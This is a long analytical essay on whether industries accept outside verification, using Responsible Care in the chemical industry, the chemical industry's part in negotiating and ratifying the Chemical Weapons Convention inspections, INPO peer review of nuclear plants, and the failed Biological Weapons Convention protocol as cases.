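The best evidence for the program comes from the same two economists who found the 15.9 percent increase. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. By their main estimate, membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar nonmember plants, showed a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants,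 which would be about 15 percent from the same starting point. They calculated that even this smaller effect avoided $180 million in losses a year.

The two estimates are far apart, which is a reason for caution, but both show fewer accidents. Members may have worked harder on accidents than on emissions because explosions are more likely than slow releases to make the news. That priority would make sense for companies trying to avoid another Bhopal. The drop in accidents benefits people who live near plants, and it counts against the view that the program was only advertising.

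### Whether trust recovered

The polls that researchers on Responsible Care usually cite end in the early 1990s, so they show how far the industry's reputation had fallen when the program started, but not whether the program repaired it. In 1990, more than 60 percent of Americans rated the industry as very harmful to the environment. In 1993, the president of a large chemical company told distributors that, according to polls, many Americans thought they would be better off without a chemical industry. In Australia, which adopted the program in 1989, a 1992 survey found that more than twice as many people worried about the chemical industry as about any other.

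However, investors became calmer in the third period that Barnett and King studied, from 1990 to 2000, when an average accident had almost no effect on the shares of other chemical companies. People might have been forgetting Bhopal, but Barnett and King tested for this and found no significant effect of the time since the disaster. The improvement was also specific to accidents at member companies, which makes it more likely that the program contributed.

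Members got no more protection than other companies. If a member had an accident, companies that had never joined benefited just as much from the calmer reaction. In 1990 only 130 of the roughly 1,500 companies in King and Lenox's sample were members, although most of the free riders were small.

Barnett and King think the program calmed people through outreach. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials about their risks, and helped each other respond quickly after accidents, while the association spent millions on advertising. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears, and that the company's openness mattered a great deal to him. Barnett and King did not measure the outreach directly, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

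If they are right, the industry got much of what it wanted from Responsible Care without outside checks and without cutting its members' pollution any faster than other companies did. Inspection can persuade people that a company is careful, but a friendly plant manager and a tour may be enough, and they cost less and expose fewer secrets. So even if the wish for public trust fully explained Responsible Care, that would not show that the same wish leads companies to accept verification.

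Outsiders could judge the program's effect on pollution only because Congress had required both members and nonmembers to report their toxic releases. King and Lenox used those reports to compare the two groups, and they note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

### Outside audits

The association took its first step toward outside checks in 1994, when it offered members an optional review. A consultant hired by the association led a team of chemical industry managers and some outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team interviewed staff and neighbors and walked around the plant. But it checked only whether the company had the required procedures, such as a written plan for transport accidents, not whether they worked. The company owned the report and decided who could see it. By July 2000 about half the members had gone through a review,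 according to Nash.

Chemical distributors, which store and deliver the manufacturers' products, accepted much stricter checks. In 1998 their trade association made on-site audits by an outside firm compulsory, and it expelled nine companies that refused. Distributors accepted the audits largely because Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors' safety practices, and distributors were tired of undergoing a different audit for every manufacturer. The manufacturers were thus demanding more proof from their distributors than they had to give the public.

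Soon their customers were asking them for proof. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The association tried to persuade the carmakers that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford doubted the program's review procedures and wanted an independent auditor.

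In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that all members would need certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) gives several reasons for the change. The program by then required little beyond what the law did, because government rules covered 75 percent of its activities in 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988. Outside groups had stopped supporting it, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from it. The association also wanted to make the program more credible to the public.

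Academic criticism may have helped. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King writes that the industry at first resisted the findings of the 2000 study, but then responded by changing the program's leadership, bringing in outside verification and setting up a system for disciplining members. King is describing the influence of his own work, although he says a federal report came to the same conclusion.

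The industry's public reply was less specific. In 2002 Terry Yosie, the program's vice president, told The Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the association was taking the criticism seriously. He pointed to the new management system, a security program with outside verification, and praise for Responsible Care at that year's United Nations summit in Johannesburg. In the newspaper's account, he did not dispute the pollution figures. Basta gave a fuller defense two years later, arguing that emissions were falling and workplaces were becoming safer while critics concentrated on the publicity. Both claims may well be true, but emissions were falling at nonmembers' plants too.

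It is hard to say which pressure mattered most. The public had distrusted the industry since at least the early 1980s, and for more than a decade the companies answered with self-assessment and optional reviews. The association announced compulsory audits in 2002, three years after the carmakers made their demand and two years after King and Lenox published their study. The design of the new rules suggests customers had a good deal of influence. Members could choose a combined certificate that covered both Responsible Care and ISO 14001, so one audit would satisfy both the association and a customer like Ford.

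The audits do not seem to have reduced emissions or accidents. In a preliminary draft, Vidovic and colleagues compared members' plants with other chemical plants from 1995 to 2010. Air emissions fell in both groups, but members' emissions remained higher throughout, and certification did not significantly change how fast they fell. Li, Khanna and Vidovic used a similar method on 1,136 plants in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) and found that certification had no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

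Both studies may have missed some of the effect. Members knew from 2002 that the audits were coming, so they may have made improvements before 2005, which would shrink any difference between the years before and after. Serious accidents are also rare enough that a modest reduction would be hard to detect. King was more hopeful, citing research that found members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. But that research appeared in 2005, the year the compulsory audits began, so it cannot show what the audits achieved.

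A more likely reason for the disappointing results is that the standard did not set any level of emissions. It required a company to have a system for setting goals and tracking progress toward them, so a company with modest goals and good records could pass. The audits were still a much more serious check than a form signed by the chief executive, because auditors visited headquarters and plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years.

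## 1987 to 1997: the chemical industry accepts and shapes treaty inspection

While the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) was letting its members assess themselves under Responsible Care, it was helping diplomats write a treaty that would send foreign inspectors into their plants. The association had supported a ban on chemical weapons since 1978, but a ban would achieve little unless governments could enforce it. Spy satellites helped little, because a country can make nerve agents or mustard gas with ordinary commercial equipment. Thiodiglycol, a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink, needs only one more reaction to become mustard agent. Inspectors would have to visit commercial plants, which earlier arms control treaties had barely covered.

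In 1984 the Reagan administration proposed a treaty banning chemical weapons. Vice President George Bush told the negotiators in Geneva that no sensible government would sign a treaty it could not verify. From then on, American companies could expect any such treaty to require inspections of their own plants.

### Rehearsing an inspection

Besides adopting its formal policy in favor of the treaty in October 1987, the CMA set up a Chemical Weapons Work Group of senior executives from ten large companies, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The group, chaired by Will Carpenter of Monsanto, met regularly with American officials to discuss the unsettled parts of the text. Other governments were consulting their companies too. In May 1987, a British minister said that his government regularly discussed the Geneva talks with the chemical industry, according to Hansard, the official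 record of Parliament.

According to the minutes of a September 1988 board meeting (Chemical Manufacturers Association, 1988), Carpenter reported productive cooperation with the Canadian, Japanese and European associations. The work group had briefed the staffs of both presidential candidates, Bush and Michael Dukakis, and was preparing trial inspections at several American plants. Carpenter thought it might need to find more plants. He expected slow progress but said that an agreement was possible within four years. The negotiators finished in September 1992.

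The first American trial inspection took place in February 1989 at an Akzo plant in West Virginia that made a commercial chemical a weapons maker could convert into nerve agents. In March 1990, at Alcolac's thiodiglycol plant in Baltimore, participants practiced the whole routine. They prepared a declaration of the plant's activities, carried out a first inspection, drew up an agreement on how later visits would work, and then held one. That September, Monsanto hosted a rehearsal of a challenge inspection, the kind one government demands when it suspects another of cheating, at a herbicide plant in Luling, Louisiana. Worldwide, governments held more than 200 trials at their own sites and at companies' plants.

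The company in the first American trial inspection estimated that preparing for it took about 100 hours and cost $10,000. Industry representatives doubted that figure because real visits by foreign inspectors would probably follow different procedures. The Pentagon estimated that a visit could cost between $200,000 and $500,000 at large, complicated sites with secret defense work, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought this estimate might be too high.

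Companies worried more about their trade secrets. The inspectors would come from many countries, including some with competing chemical industries. In January 1989 Carpenter told a scientific meeting that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential." Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, quoted the remark at a hearing eight years later (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). Carpenter was already leading the industry's work for the treaty when he made the remark, so the companies had apparently decided to support inspection before they knew whether they could protect their secrets.

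In September 1989, about 400 delegates attended a conference in Canberra, Australia. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* described it as the first meeting between chemical manufacturers and the governments negotiating a chemical weapons ban. The manufacturers attending represented about 95 percent of the world's production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe issued a seven-point statement expressing "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare" and calling for the destruction of all stockpiles and weapons plants.

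The conference also led to an international industry forum, which met regularly in Geneva and advised the negotiators. The forum probably mattered more than the statement. The Office of Technology Assessment credits it with several provisions that made inspections less intrusive and protected confidential information. Carpenter later said the industry had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty needed.

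### The proposal to inspect more plants

In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts asked the negotiators to expand their plan to include random inspections of every plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. Until then the plan had concentrated on plants that made dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses. Most of these plants were in Western countries.

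Asking for more inspection had commercial advantages for the companies. Any single plant would face only a small chance of a visit, and competitors in developing countries would be subject to inspection too. The associations would accept the wider coverage only if the negotiators wrote procedures that let companies protect their legitimate business interests. The proposal also had a security benefit, because a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to choose an ordinary plant that inspectors never visited.

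Governments then narrowed the companies' proposal. The United States liked the idea at first but came to worry that random inspections could reach sensitive military sites that made or stored the listed chemicals. Some developing countries feared that inspections would hold back their young chemical industries. The final treaty covered many more plants than the earlier plan, but fewer than the companies had suggested.

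Rene Van Sloten, an official of the European chemical association, gave a grander account of the industry's role in *Industry enhances cooperation with OPCW*, a 2017 interview from the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), the industry's world body. He said the industry had offered to open plants to inspectors "anytime anywhere", and that the offer led to a breakthrough. He may have been thinking of the 1991 proposal. But he was an industry official describing events from a quarter of a century earlier, and the companies ended up with far more comfortable terms than "anytime anywhere" suggests.

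### What the companies agreed to

The treaty sorts chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how much civilian industry needs them. The most dangerous are on Schedule 1. Schedules 2 and 3 list chemicals with increasingly large commercial uses, and a fourth group takes in plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals. The limits on routine inspections are different for each group:

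| Chemicals at the plant | Advance notice | Maximum length | Maximum visits to one site per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as the nerve agent sarin | 24 hours | Set in an agreement for each plant | Depends on the plant |
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | 48 hours | 96 hours | 2 |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that industry now uses in bulk | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 |
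| Other organic chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 |

A separate limit applies to the last two groups together. Each year, a country has to accept at most three inspections plus 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country reaches that maximum at 340 declared sites. The United States expected to declare about 2,000 sites, which would have allowed up to 103 inspections a year without the cap. The cap therefore benefited countries with very large chemical industries.

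Companies also had to file annual declarations. Those that handled Schedule 2 chemicals had to report how much they made, processed, used, imported and exported, and what they planned for the following year. Most others had much less to report. By 1997 the Commerce Department had drafted a three-page form for makers of unlisted organic chemicals. They would have to give little more than an address and a rough range of production, and would not have to name the chemicals they made.

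In return, companies got several ways to protect their secrets. The main one was the facility agreement, which sets out in advance where inspectors may go, what records they may see and where they may take samples. The treaty requires one for plants with Schedule 1 chemicals and normally for those with Schedule 2 chemicals. Other plants can have one if their government wants it. The managers of a plant that uses a secret catalyst, for example, could give inspectors samples of the raw material and the finished product, but not of the mixture in between. If the inspectors remained suspicious, the managers would have to satisfy them in some other way, perhaps by showing more records.

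The negotiators developed managed access for challenge inspections. Under this procedure, the government and the plant's managers bargain with the inspectors over what the inspectors may see, and the managers can cover sensitive equipment beforehand. They need to show only enough to prove that the plant complies with the treaty. A three-quarters majority of the treaty organization's executive council can also stop a challenge it considers frivolous or abusive.

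Companies also preferred routine inspections because they hoped regular visits would make challenge inspections rare. A challenge inspection amounts to a public accusation of making chemical weapons, so this preference was partly about reputation, though the concern was much narrower than the industry's bad name.

### The fight in the Senate

The United States and more than 130 other countries signed the treaty in January 1993. Ratification required a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and most people in Washington expected it to pass easily. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) explains how the treaty nearly failed. The three worked at the Stimson Center, a research institute whose staff helped organize the campaign for ratification, so their account comes from the winning side.

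The Clinton administration did little to promote the treaty at first, and in September 1996 it asked the Senate to withdraw it from consideration rather than risk defeat. Seven weeks later Hungary became the 65th country to ratify, so the treaty would take effect on April 29, 1997, whether or not the United States had joined.

The treaty's trade penalties would start at the deadline. Buyers in countries outside the treaty would have to certify that they would not put Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals to a forbidden use. Three years after the treaty took effect, its members would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with those countries altogether, while the certificates for Schedule 3 chemicals would continue. American negotiators had wanted these rules to put pressure on hostile governments, but the rules would apply to American companies if the Senate rejected the treaty.

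The CMA used this threat in its lobbying. *Industry strongly supports CWC*, a 1997 fact sheet from the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, repeats the association's estimate that $600 million a year in sales was at risk. Helms challenged this figure at the hearing on April 15, 1997, pointing out that in March the association had lowered its estimate of lost exports to at most $227 million. Fred Webber, the association's president, replied that the correct figure was $500 million to $600 million for imports and exports combined.

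Helms then said that more than half of the new figure came from one pesticide, Amiton, which American companies sold mostly to countries that had not ratified the treaty. Webber did not have the numbers and promised to send an analysis, which was not available when the committee printed the hearing. If Helms was right, the United States would not have lost those sales by staying out. Amiton is on Schedule 2, so joining would have ended those sales after three years unless the buyers joined too. Even the original estimate of $600 million was 1 percent of the industry's exports of about $60 billion a year. Webber called the estimate the tip of the iceberg, but the hearing contains no evidence of larger losses.

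Webber also brought a letter supporting the treaty from the CMA's board, whose members came from companies such as Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Occidental. He said that protecting confidential information had been the industry's top priority in the negotiations, and that it had succeeded. Senators did not always expect a chemical lobbyist to support the treaty. In Remillard's *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), an executive of the association complains that "the senator acts surprised" every time he tries to sell it.

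Opponents mainly argued that the treaty would not work because countries such as Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea would stay out or cheat. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, wanted a new treaty that would let the United States keep some chemical weapons and exempt it from intrusive inspections.

Opponents also said the treaty would hurt American business. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the committee about a mock inspection at a rocket propellant plant. Analysts had used samples taken outside the building to work out the propellant's ingredients and much of how the plant made it, all of which was classified. She argued that managed access could not prevent this kind of leak. A Commerce Department official replied that escorts had procedures for controlling the inspectors' equipment. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical,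 a Houston company, feared that competitors would copy its processes.

Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, thought that large companies supported the treaty because they could cope with the paperwork, and said that their skill in dealing with governments was a barrier to smaller competitors. The Office of Technology Assessment had also warned that the reporting would burden small firms more. But most of the groups representing small firms do not seem to have shared this concern. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 260 members were mostly small businesses, supported ratification too, according to the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Business backs the CWC*. The main lobby for small businesses in general denied opposing the treaty and said it would not affect its members.

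Companies did not all agree, even within the CMA. At the hearing Bailey read out a letter of concern from the chief executive of Sterling Chemicals. The day before, according to Webber, Sterling's vice chairman had signed the board's letter in favor.

On April 24 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Republicans split 29 to 26. Industry support was only one reason. Retired generals had endorsed the treaty, Bob Dole had changed his mind and backed it, and President Clinton had made concessions to Helms on other matters, such as reorganizing the State Department. Still, Krepon and colleagues think chemical companies kept the critics from scaring off more senators, by telling senators directly that the inspections were acceptable and that staying out of the treaty would hurt the companies' business.

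The Senate attached 28 conditions, one of which forbids inspectors to take samples out of the United States. The treaty allowed them to send a sample to an outside laboratory if tests at the plant were inconclusive, which can happen when a violator has cleaned the equipment or used it to make a closely related pesticide. Krepon expected China, Russia and Iran to copy the American rule, which would make it harder to catch violations there. He blames the White House staff for conceding the point before they really had to, while Smithson, in the same volume, says Senate staff insisted on it.

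Neither of them says that the chemical industry asked for the condition, and Webber had testified that the treaty already protected companies well enough. The American government had narrowed inspections in 1991 to protect military sites, and it now weakened them again, partly to protect trade secrets that the companies' association considered safe.

### Public and private reasons

In public, the industry gave moral reasons first. Webber called the treaty "the right thing to do," a message lobbyists also wore on buttons, and said companies had a special responsibility to prevent the misuse of their products. The association was also open about its business reasons, speaking of lost exports and telling senators, "we helped write the provisions."

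There is less evidence of what executives said in private. The minutes from September 1988 record what the Chemical Weapons Work Group had done but not why. At that meeting, the board approved Responsible Care, on a proposal from its Public Perception Committee, and discussed a plan for cutting toxic releases that would respond to "public concerns". The treaty came up separately, and the entry on it does not mention the public. This suggests that the executives did not see the treaty mainly as a publicity project. The evidence is weak, though, because the entry is one paragraph long and the board had declared its support the year before. The minutes don't mention exports in connection with the treaty either.

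The industry's later explanation is less convincing. In *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2008), the International Council of Chemical Associations described its support for the treaty as "a natural extension" of Responsible Care. But when the American association's board adopted Responsible Care, the association had already supported a ban for ten years and had had a formal policy for almost a year.

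Wanting a better reputation explains why the companies did not fight the treaty. In the 1920s, part of the industry had helped stop the Geneva Protocol in the Senate. In 1997, opponents of the new treaty fell only eight votes short of the 34 they needed to block it there, and they might well have found those votes with the chemical industry's support. By then, the treaty's trade penalties meant that companies stood to lose exports if they opposed it. In 1987 the treaty did not exist yet, so they could have opposed the idea without losing any exports, but they would have been seen as defending poison gas after napalm, Agent Orange and Bhopal. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment thought producers were unlikely to oppose ratification openly because the public so strongly favored a ban. A 1997 poll found 84 percent of Americans for the treaty and 13 percent against.

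The CMA's members spent years on trial inspections and draft procedures. The best explanation is that they wanted to shape the rules, because they thought a treaty was fairly likely and knew they would have to comply with it. If they had only wanted to avoid looking bad, they could have endorsed the treaty and left the details to the diplomats. Their support also depended on how the rules turned out. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that companies might turn against the treaty if the inspections proved too burdensome, although by 1997 Webber was writing to senators of the industry's "unconditional support".

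Trade mattered in two ways. The 1991 proposal would have spread the burden of inspection to foreign competitors, which was a commercial motive, though perhaps not the only one. The penalties on non-members came later, so they don't explain the 1987 policy well, but they probably explain much of the urgency of the lobbying in 1996 and 1997. They affected a small part of the industry's trade. Steve Forbes, the magazine publisher, told the Senate committee that the industry wanted "blood money" from selling dangerous chemicals to hostile countries. Webber said that he was outraged. The administration promised to keep its existing controls on such exports, and a condition in the Senate's resolution repeated that promise, so the industry had little to gain from such sales.

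Probably none of these motives would have been enough alone. Companies concerned about their reputation could not openly oppose the treaty and were willing to discuss inspection, but that concern would not have led them to expose valuable secrets. Helping to shape the treaty let them reduce the risk to those secrets to a level they could accept. If they had not feared looking like defenders of chemical weapons, they could have used the same influence to keep inspectors out of commercial plants altogether. Winzoski's argument that the industry accepted costly rules to repair its image therefore explains its support for a ban better than it explains the terms of the inspections. By the time the Senate voted, trade may have been the strongest of the three motives, since the terms were settled and the penalties were about to begin.

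Bhopal's influence is easy to exaggerate. The association had declared its support in 1978, and the Reagan administration made its proposal several months before the leak, so Bhopal cannot have caused either. It may have helped turn a general position into the formal policy of October 1987, because an industry with such a bad reputation had even more reason to avoid a quarrel over poison gas. But by then the negotiations had also become more serious, Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, and Congress had voted in 1985 to destroy the American stockpile. No document from the time connects the 1987 policy to Bhopal.

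The inspections also could not have prevented another Bhopal or reassured people who feared one. Treaty inspectors check whether a plant is making weapons, not its safety valves or emergency plans, so a plant can pass every inspection and still have an accident that poisons people nearby. If companies had mainly wanted to calm the people living near their plants, independent safety audits would have worked far better, and the association did not require those until 2005.

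### Inspection in practice

International inspectors first visited a commercial plant in the United States in May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that handles these visits, marked the 100th in November 2008. Visits had averaged about one a month, with no reported loss of confidential business information. Webber had told the Senate that about 200 American facilities would have to submit reports and accept inspections. If all the visits had gone to those 200, each would have been inspected about once every 17 years on average.

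Nobody seems to have published what these visits cost the companies. If a typical visit cost as much as the first trial in 1989, the American industry would have spent about $120,000 a year on hosting inspectors. The real figure was probably higher, since this estimate covers only preparation and leaves out the yearly paperwork. At the Pentagon's highest estimate of $500,000 a visit, the total would have been $6 million a year, for an industry that sold more than $365 billion of chemicals in 1997.

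The fears about trade secrets have mostly not come true either. In 2008 the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) reported no major problems with how the inspectors' organization, the OPCW, had handled confidential information. According to ICCA, the OPCW had carried out about 2,000 inspections at industrial plants around the world by 2017 without finding a significant violation. Unnoticed leaks may not appear in such reports, but companies that had lost valuable secrets would presumably have complained.

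The industry still backs the treaty. National associations must commit to it before joining the world body, which began a formal dialogue with the OPCW in 2015. The companies have been less keen on tougher inspections. In the 2008 paper, they objected to making routine visits more intensive and said that the problems with sampling were not an urgent priority. The paper describes routine inspections as a way to build confidence "rather than for detecting violations", and says that a government with real suspicions should request a challenge inspection. In 1993, by contrast, the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that routine inspections were meant to detect, and so deter, weapons production at declared plants.

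## 1979 to 2001: nuclear power and pharmaceuticals as tests of the reputation explanation

The chemical industry had a bad reputation, exports to protect and a treaty it could help write, so we cannot tell from its history alone how much each mattered. Two other American industries faced a different mix of pressures. Nuclear power companies suffered a frightening accident in 1979, but they sold their electricity at home and faced no new treaty. Drug and biotechnology companies faced a proposed inspection treaty in the 1990s, but no scandal had linked them to weapons.

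### Hostages of each other

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months after its report, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. That commission examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO was evaluating plants by 1981, whereas the chemical industry took 21 years after Bhopal to make outside audits compulsory.

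INPO's founders first wanted a board of outsiders. They dropped the idea because the industry might not have accepted such a board as legitimate, as Taylor and Wolak (2012) report in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*. Chief executives of the companies that INPO inspects sit on its board instead.

Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO based on more than a hundred interviews, uses the same image for its title. A utility could run its reactors perfectly and still lose them if an accident somewhere else turned the country against nuclear power. Taylor and Wolak point out that this could happen because there are other ways to make electricity, and several European countries did decide to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima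 disaster in 2011. No country could give up chemicals, so Dow and DuPont might lose sales or face new laws after someone else's accident, but they were unlikely to lose their whole business.

INPO still explains its work in these terms. In an interview with Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Place, an INPO executive, said that newcomers need to understand the "social license" each utility depends on, because a serious event at any plant causes trouble for all utilities.

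The utilities also had financial reasons to act. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal nuclear liability law, all operators may have to help pay for an accident at one plant. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it drove the utilities to set up INPO. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) emphasizes a different cost: operators realized after Three Mile Island that they faced large uninsured risks at their own plants. The accident heightened all these fears at once, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered most.

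### Inspection by peers

An INPO inspection team has about 20 members. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. As of 2011, a team visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. It spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site, and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. Inspectors watched plant staff deal with simulated problems and looked at how the plant learned from its mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want managers to just tick boxes.

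INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5, which triggers a shutdown. About 40 percent of sites had a 1 in 2011, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president shows the chief executives slides of the grades in a private room, and anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. Taylor and Wolak quote one executive who called the method "management by embarrassment" and said the slides hit you "right between the eyeballs".

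Embarrassment did not work at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where INPO found workers asleep on the job. INPO reported serious problems there from December 1984 onward, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little about them. INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but its concerns prompted the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to order a shutdown. An industry panel then criticized the company's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. Andrew King argues in an article for Tuck School of Business that effective industry programs rely on outside force, such as the threat of government regulation, to discipline their members.

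The utilities also have a financial reason to listen to INPO. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants and losses from power interruptions. NEIL considers INPO's ratings and charges the best sites less. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would get equivalent oversight, and its insurance would be in doubt. By 2011 none had left. The Price-Anderson system doesn't reward careful operators in this way because, as Trout notes, its rates are essentially flat. NEIL thus helped INPO keep every company in its program, which the chemical association could never do.

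### Did reactors become safer?

The United States has not had another major reactor accident since Three Mile Island, and its reactors became much more reliable. They ran about 60 percent of the time a year after the accident and more than 90 percent of the time by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Taylor and Wolak cite research showing that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after the accident than before it, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. One would expect this pattern if INPO was pressuring the worst performers. But plants with unusually bad records often improve anyway, because their records are partly due to bad luck.

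Other changes probably helped. The NRC changed how it regulated plants, and fewer, more experienced companies took over their operation. State regulators and new electricity markets rewarded owners for keeping their reactors running. Even NEI, the industry's own lobby, lists INPO as only one of several causes in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). The Union of Concerned Scientists is more critical. It points to 14 special inspections that the NRC launched in 2010 after near-misses and other problems, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for its services.

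INPO's share of the improvement is hard to work out because every American nuclear utility belongs to it, whereas researchers studying Responsible Care could compare its members with chemical companies that had stayed out.

INPO may well have paid for itself. Its 2010 budget of $99 million was about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 91 percent of the time instead of 60 percent produces about 2.7 million more megawatt-hours a year. Using Taylor and Wolak's figures of $50 per megawatt-hour for the wholesale price and $15 for running costs, the extra power is worth about $95 million. INPO would have earned back its fees if it caused 1 percent of that gain, not counting what plants spent on hosting inspectors and fixing what they found. This return may help explain why the utilities kept paying for INPO, but not why they founded it in 1979, when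 they could not have counted on such a gain.

### What the public does not see

INPO originally sent its plant evaluations to the whole industry. Rees noticed that the inspectors were softening their criticism because chief executives were nervous about the possible consequences. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, and its head later said that discussions became more candid.

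GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) records INPO's arguments that publishing the reports would make plant workers less open with inspectors and might lead a utility worried about public criticism to do only what the rules required. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold reports INPO had given it voluntarily, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992).

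NRC inspectors have to read INPO's evaluations, though they may not keep copies, and INPO tells the NRC about serious problems. But GAO found that the arrangement reduced what the government told the public. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. That was few compared with the roughly 90 notices the NRC published each year, and utilities still had to report the events. The NRC had also cut back one type of inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work.

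INPO therefore addresses the fear of another accident much better than a demand for openness. Its grades can reassure other utilities, their insurer and the regulator, but people living near a plant never see them. If the utilities had mainly wanted to prove themselves to the public, they would presumably have published at least the good grades.

Utilities could let each other into their plants because they had few secrets to protect. They used a small number of reactor designs, and regulators set the prices most of them could charge. The oil spill commission thought a similar program would be harder to set up for offshore drilling, where companies feared revealing their technology to competitors. Place told Gallier that developers of new reactors also want to protect their designs, and that INPO is preparing nondisclosure agreements so it can talk to some of them.

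### The protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. Its members began negotiating a protocol to add them in 1995. By 2001 the draft included visits to randomly chosen plants and laboratories that governments had declared, and investigations at short notice when one country suspected another of cheating. That July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the protocol, and the talks collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

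In the usual account, drug and biotechnology companies helped defeat the protocol because they feared losing trade secrets. Democracy Now!'s *Confidential Bush Administration Review Urges Scrapping Protocol Enforcing Ban of Biological Weapons*, from May 2001, counts them among the protocol's most powerful opponents. In 1998 PhRMA, the main American drug industry association, had warned that declarations and inspections could expose proprietary information, harm companies' reputations and raise the cost of medicines. BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* quotes the warning.

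Winzoski's thesis credits the chemical industry with a "tremendous contribution" to the chemical weapons treaty, but finds that the drug and biotechnology industry played only a minor role in the American decision on the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Bush administration's review found 37 serious problems with the draft. Officials mentioned the burden on companies, but they also argued that inspections would miss violators, create a false sense of security and expose secret government research on biological defense.

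Some people doubted that any inspections could work. *Obstacles to the U.S. for Supporting Verifications in the BWC* quotes Christopher Shays, chairman of a House subcommittee, who pointed out that the same microbe and equipment can make a vaccine one day and a weapon the next. Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have stalled even without the American rejection, because some countries wanted to weaken the convention.

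The Arms Control Association argued in 2001 that the draft already met American concerns about confidentiality. If that is right, protecting companies was a poor reason to reject it, and the government's other objections probably mattered more. The companies may still have influenced the decision indirectly, because the more the negotiators did to protect trade secrets, the easier it became to argue that inspectors would never catch anyone.

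### Why the drug companies held back

Even if the drug companies did not cause the protocol to fail, they did far less for it than the chemical companies had done for their treaty. In 2004, three years after the talks collapsed, the Washington research institute CSIS was still asking industry experts to plan trial inspections, and it cited the chemical industry's earlier help as an example to follow.

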